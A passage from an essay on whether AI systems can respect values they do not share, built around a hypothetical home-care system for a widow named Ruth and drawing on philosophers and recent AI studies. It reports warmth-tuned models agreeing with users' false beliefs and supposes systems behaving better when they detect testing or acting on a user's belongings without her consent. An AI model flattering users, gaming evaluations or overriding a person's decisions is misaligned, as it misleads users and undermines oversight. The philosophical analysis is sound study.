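But commercial motives don't explain everything. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only for warmer wording, without using ratings from users or trying to keep anyone talking, and the models still started agreeing with false beliefs. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another, so a model that learns one habit from human text picks up the other. In that sense, the models did get warmth wrong, by treating agreement as part of it.

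It is harder to say whether they misunderstood it. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had probably retained basic facts, such as that the Earth is round. They may also have been able to explain, if asked, that agreeing with a sad person's mistake isn't kind, but the study didn't test this. If they could, the problem would be closer to failing to act on an understanding of kindness than to lacking one.

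Removing the profit wouldn't fix the problem with the proxy either. Suppose a well-meaning charity ran Ruth's system for free and trained it on her ratings of her evening conversations with it. She might give every conversation a thumbs-up in the same month that she stopped speaking to her daughter.

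## Respecting values one does not share

Respect is easier to see between people who disagree. Suppose an atheist goes to a temple with a friend. She takes off her shoes and keeps quiet during the prayers, although she doesn't believe any god hears them. She doesn't have to admire the prayers to do this, only to accept that her friend's worship limits what she may do there. A system that agrees with everything a person says doesn't show this kind of respect, and neither does one that overrules people for their own good.

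The philosopher Stephen Darwall separated these two attitudes in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). Appraisal respect is esteem, such as a pianist's admiration for a better pianist. Recognition respect means giving something proper weight in deciding what to do, which can include ruling out some actions. The atheist does not esteem the prayers, but she gives weight to the fact that her friend is a person who lives by them. Ruth's neighbour does much the same when he carries compost for a hobby he thinks is daft.

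But another visitor might keep quiet only because a guard is watching, not out of respect. To tell the two visitors apart, you would have to see what they do when the guard leaves.

### What respect requires of Ruth's system

Ruth's husband's boots still stand by the back door, although nobody has worn them for six years. The system is trying to clear away things she could trip over. To respect what the boots mean to her, it would have to do four things:

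1. Recognise the value. The system has to work out that the boots aren't clutter, even if Ruth has never mentioned them.
2. Treat the value as a limit. If the boots were just another item in a calculation, a tiny drop in the risk of a fall could outweigh them. As a limit, they stay where they are unless Ruth agrees to move them.
3. Leave the decision with her. The system can tell her that the boots are in a bad place, and tell her again if she stumbles over them. It can't have the cleaner put them away while she is asleep.
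4. Accept correction. If Ruth says the boots can go a foot to the left but not in the cupboard, the system arranges that and doesn't bring up the cupboard again next week.

The system could do all this without valuing the boots. On Scheffler's account, valuing them would require emotions. The limit isn't absolute, since anyone would kick the boots aside in a fire. The third requirement also depends on Ruth still being able to make the decision. If she had severe dementia, someone else might have to make it, and what she used to want would matter a great deal.

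### When to ask

Leaving a decision with Ruth often means asking her, and a goal-directed system can have its own reason to ask. Suppose the system is 80% sure that she wants her garden tools removed, because she hasn't touched them for months. Removing them is worth 5 points if the system is right and costs 40 if it is wrong. Asking costs 1 point for the bother, and the system then does what she says. The expected scores are:

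- removing the tools: 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4
- doing nothing: 0
- asking: 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3

So the system asks. But if it is 99% sure, removing the tools scores 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 40 = 4.55, while asking scores 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95, so it goes ahead without asking her. The system switches at 97.5%, where the expected loss from a mistake (0.025 × 40) equals the 1-point penalty for asking.

An overconfident system therefore stops asking too soon. If it claims to be 99% sure when it is right only 80% of the time, it calculates an expected score of 4.55 points but averages −4. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. In one of its experiments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly guessed which emoji went with a tweet. The rate at which each model repeated its most common answer exceeded its accuracy by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for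 DeepSeek-V3. A system that judged its certainty by how consistently it answered would be badly overconfident on this task. However, both models are old, and guessing emojis is very different from guessing what a widow wants done with her spade.

Even if the 99% estimate is well founded, the calculation subtracts points for guessing wrong but not for making a decision about Ruth's tools that is hers to make. A neighbour who was 99% sure that she wanted them gone would still ask her. A designer could make the system do the same before it gets rid of anything she owns, however sure it is. At 99% confidence, that rule loses 0.6 points each time, which seems small. But a system that asked before throwing out every teabag would be unbearable, so the designer would still have to decide which choices require a question.

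### How much understanding respect needs

A system can make up for some gaps in its understanding by asking, but only if it sees that there is something to ask about. When it took over Ruth's grocery shopping, it would have asked whether she minded only if it had understood that walking to the shop might matter to her. It also has to ask tactfully. A question about the boots on the anniversary of her husband's death would do much more than 1 point of harm. And it has to understand the answer, since "Oh, do what you like, dear" may not be permission.

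So respect still takes a good deal of moral understanding, especially the ability to recognise a value in a new situation. It takes less than acting well without asking, because Ruth can supply the details. It doesn't obviously require knowing the value from experience. The atheist can behave well in the temple even though she has never felt the presence of a god. But she has felt many other things, and philosophers disagree about whether something that had never felt anything could respect anyone.

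### A sense of justice without feeling

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine without feelings could have a sense of justice. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two capacities make someone a full and equal member of society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to be motivated by them rather than merely comply with them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is good for oneself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system has these capacities, and they expect a future one to have them only if somebody deliberately builds them in.

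The sense of justice is the part relevant to respect. For Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, respecting someone means accepting an obligation to justify your actions to them in terms they could find reasonable. Understanding and applying fair terms are matters of thinking, so a lack of feeling does not obviously prevent either. Acting from them is harder because it seems to require the right sort of motive.

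To deal with this, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls included the motive. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, like the visitor who is quiet because of the guard. Their good behaviour would collapse as soon as the balance of power changed, which makes them a problem whatever they feel. So a citizen needs a commitment that holds even when it is inconvenient, and training might produce one in a machine that feels nothing. Researchers could also test the machine more thoroughly than they can test people. They could, for example, simulate votes that put it sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and check whether it keeps to fair terms in both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a clever system might notice that it was being tested and behave better than usual.

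Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument is weakest in its step from reliable behaviour to commitment. One mechanism they suggest is software that monitors an agent's plans and blocks bad ones. Suppose Ruth's system kept planning to sell her jewellery and a filter stopped it every time. Its behaviour would be perfectly reliable, but few people would call it respectful. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that the agent is the whole system, including the filter, much as Searle's critics said about the Chinese room. The case for commitment is stronger when training has shaped the plans themselves, so that the system doesn't consider selling the jewellery.

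Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Rawls. Semler argues that a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, needs four main capacities. It must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler then examines whether any of these requires consciousness.

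A man called Aleks can walk home by a short route that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short route, and change his route because of it. Semler argues that something without feelings could do all three, since it can get information about pain in other ways. Semler uses Hills's list of six abilities to describe moral understanding, and points out that they involve reasoning and explaining, not feeling.

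Semler also argues that a man can understand why a woman's treatment at work matters morally, although he has never been in her position. If we said he couldn't, we would excuse him too easily. But the man, like the midwife who has never given birth, has other feelings to draw on, and a machine may have none. The revised version of the chapter, Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), addresses the machine's case more directly by describing an entity that knows everything about pain except how it feels. The entity knows that people want pain to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler argues that this is enough for it to know its obligations.

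Semler nevertheless argues that the systems that existed when the thesis appeared lacked the beliefs and desires that real action requires. Semler also argues that handing moral decisions to such systems is wrong even if their answers are accurate, because what should have been somebody's action then becomes mere behaviour.

### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, who co-supervised Semler's thesis with Hills, had argued for the opposite view in *Moral zombies* (2021). She imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do, including giving to charity and standing up for victims of injustice, but feel nothing. She argues that they couldn't be moral agents. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. For a machine that feels nothing, she writes,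 values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She accepts that people can empathise with pains they haven't had, but only because they have felt pleasure and pain themselves.

This argument seems stronger against caring than against respecting. The zombie might move its foot because the woman objects, and it can take her objection as a reason without knowing what pain is like. People often respect one another in this way. The atheist isn't moved by her friend's reasons for praying, but she still keeps quiet. If she deferred only to reasons that moved her, she would never respect a value she didn't share.

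Véliz also argues that instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. For example, a machine with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. She adds that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. That fairly described the software she had in mind, such as programs that select job candidates. A language model, however, will often change its answer when a user gives it a reason, good or bad, so the objection now has to be that the model doesn't treat the reason as a reason.

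Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a related objection to autonomous weapons in 2015. They imagined a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. Even if he kills only legitimate targets, he does it for terrible reasons. They argued that a machine can't act for the right reasons either, so something is wrong with letting it kill even if it never makes a mistake. They also argued that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody could program a machine to have it. Semler replies that this second argument is about how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness, since a machine could deliberate without a rulebook.

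Like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only because it is good for business, the racist soldier may behave badly once circumstances change. A test like the one with simulated votes might reveal this problem in a machine. But people also care about others' reasons even when those reasons make no difference to behavior. Ruth might want someone to leave the boots alone because they understand what she has lost. If she learned that the system left them alone because of a line in its training documents, she might be a little sad, even though the boots were still by the door.

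Véliz's most practical worry, like Boran's, is that people will blame the machine and let its makers escape responsibility. So however philosophers settle the debate about zombies, Ruth should be able to complain to a company if her tools end up at the tip.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models both to care about people and to accept correction. The constitution it published for them in January 2026, by Amanda Askell and colleagues, describes the character and values the company wants them to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it deals with and to be beneficial "to the world at large", a line that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote. The company also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude can object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something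 it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use lies or sabotage to stop people from correcting it.

A model's good values and its acceptance of human oversight are each meant to limit the damage if the other fails. If training gives the model bad values without anyone noticing, people can still correct it. If oversight fails, a model with good values may still behave decently. This protection depends on training having produced at least one of the two, and a written document can't guarantee that it has.

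Accepting oversight is also different from deferring to Ruth. The constitution deals separately with users' choices, and says that if someone wants to do something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude can express concern but should generally lean towards respecting their decision. Gardening on a frosty morning at 84 fits that description fairly well. Ruth's case is more complicated because her daughter gave the instructions and Ruth has to live with the results.

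Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holds that a machine has no ethics of its own if it only follows principles that engineers gave it. To have its own, it would have to derive its principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer a similar complaint by pointing out that people also get many of their values from their upbringing. For Ruth, it may matter more whether the system takes her disagreement into account. A machine that had worked out its own ethics might be harder to correct than one that hadn't.

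### The values that models start from

People with unusual values most need a system to respect values it doesn't share. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They gave each model 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, then scored the models and the people on Schwartz's ten values.

The people fell into five broad groups. The largest, at 37%, scored high on stimulation (a liking for novelty and challenge) and self-direction, while another 24% had subdued scores on all ten values. The advanced models clustered together, mostly near the smallest group, which made up about 10% of people and scored very high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Most models differed more from the country most similar to them than the two most different countries differed from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude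 that the models don't reflect the diversity of human values.

In 11 of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues list, the answers varied less than those of any country's population. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one person's answers would probably vary less too. The models also differed a lot from one another, with a dispersion score of 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 0.065 for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the distance between people and models might be explained by the fact that the people answered a survey while the models responded to specially designed scenarios.

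A model with a narrow set of values could still respect other people's, as the atheist does. The danger is that it will fall back on its own values when it has to guess. A model that favours stimulation might keep suggesting salsa classes to Ruth, even if she likes routine. A human carer with this habit would annoy a few clients, who could ask for somebody else. If most models lean the same way, switching systems might not help.

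Such guesses would harm only the people whose preferences are less common, as the example of the garden tools shows. Suppose a company looks after 10,000 people who have stopped gardening, and 80% of them want their tools removed. If the system treats everyone as typical, it pleases 8,000 people but takes away tools that the other 2,000 still wanted. With the same scores as before, that averages −4 points per person, compared with 3 if it had asked everyone.

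They may not be able to fully correct the system afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report that a simple prompt can shift some of a model's values, but others change only when developers retrain the model. Ruth can tell her system that she doesn't want to try anything new, but she can't retrain it.
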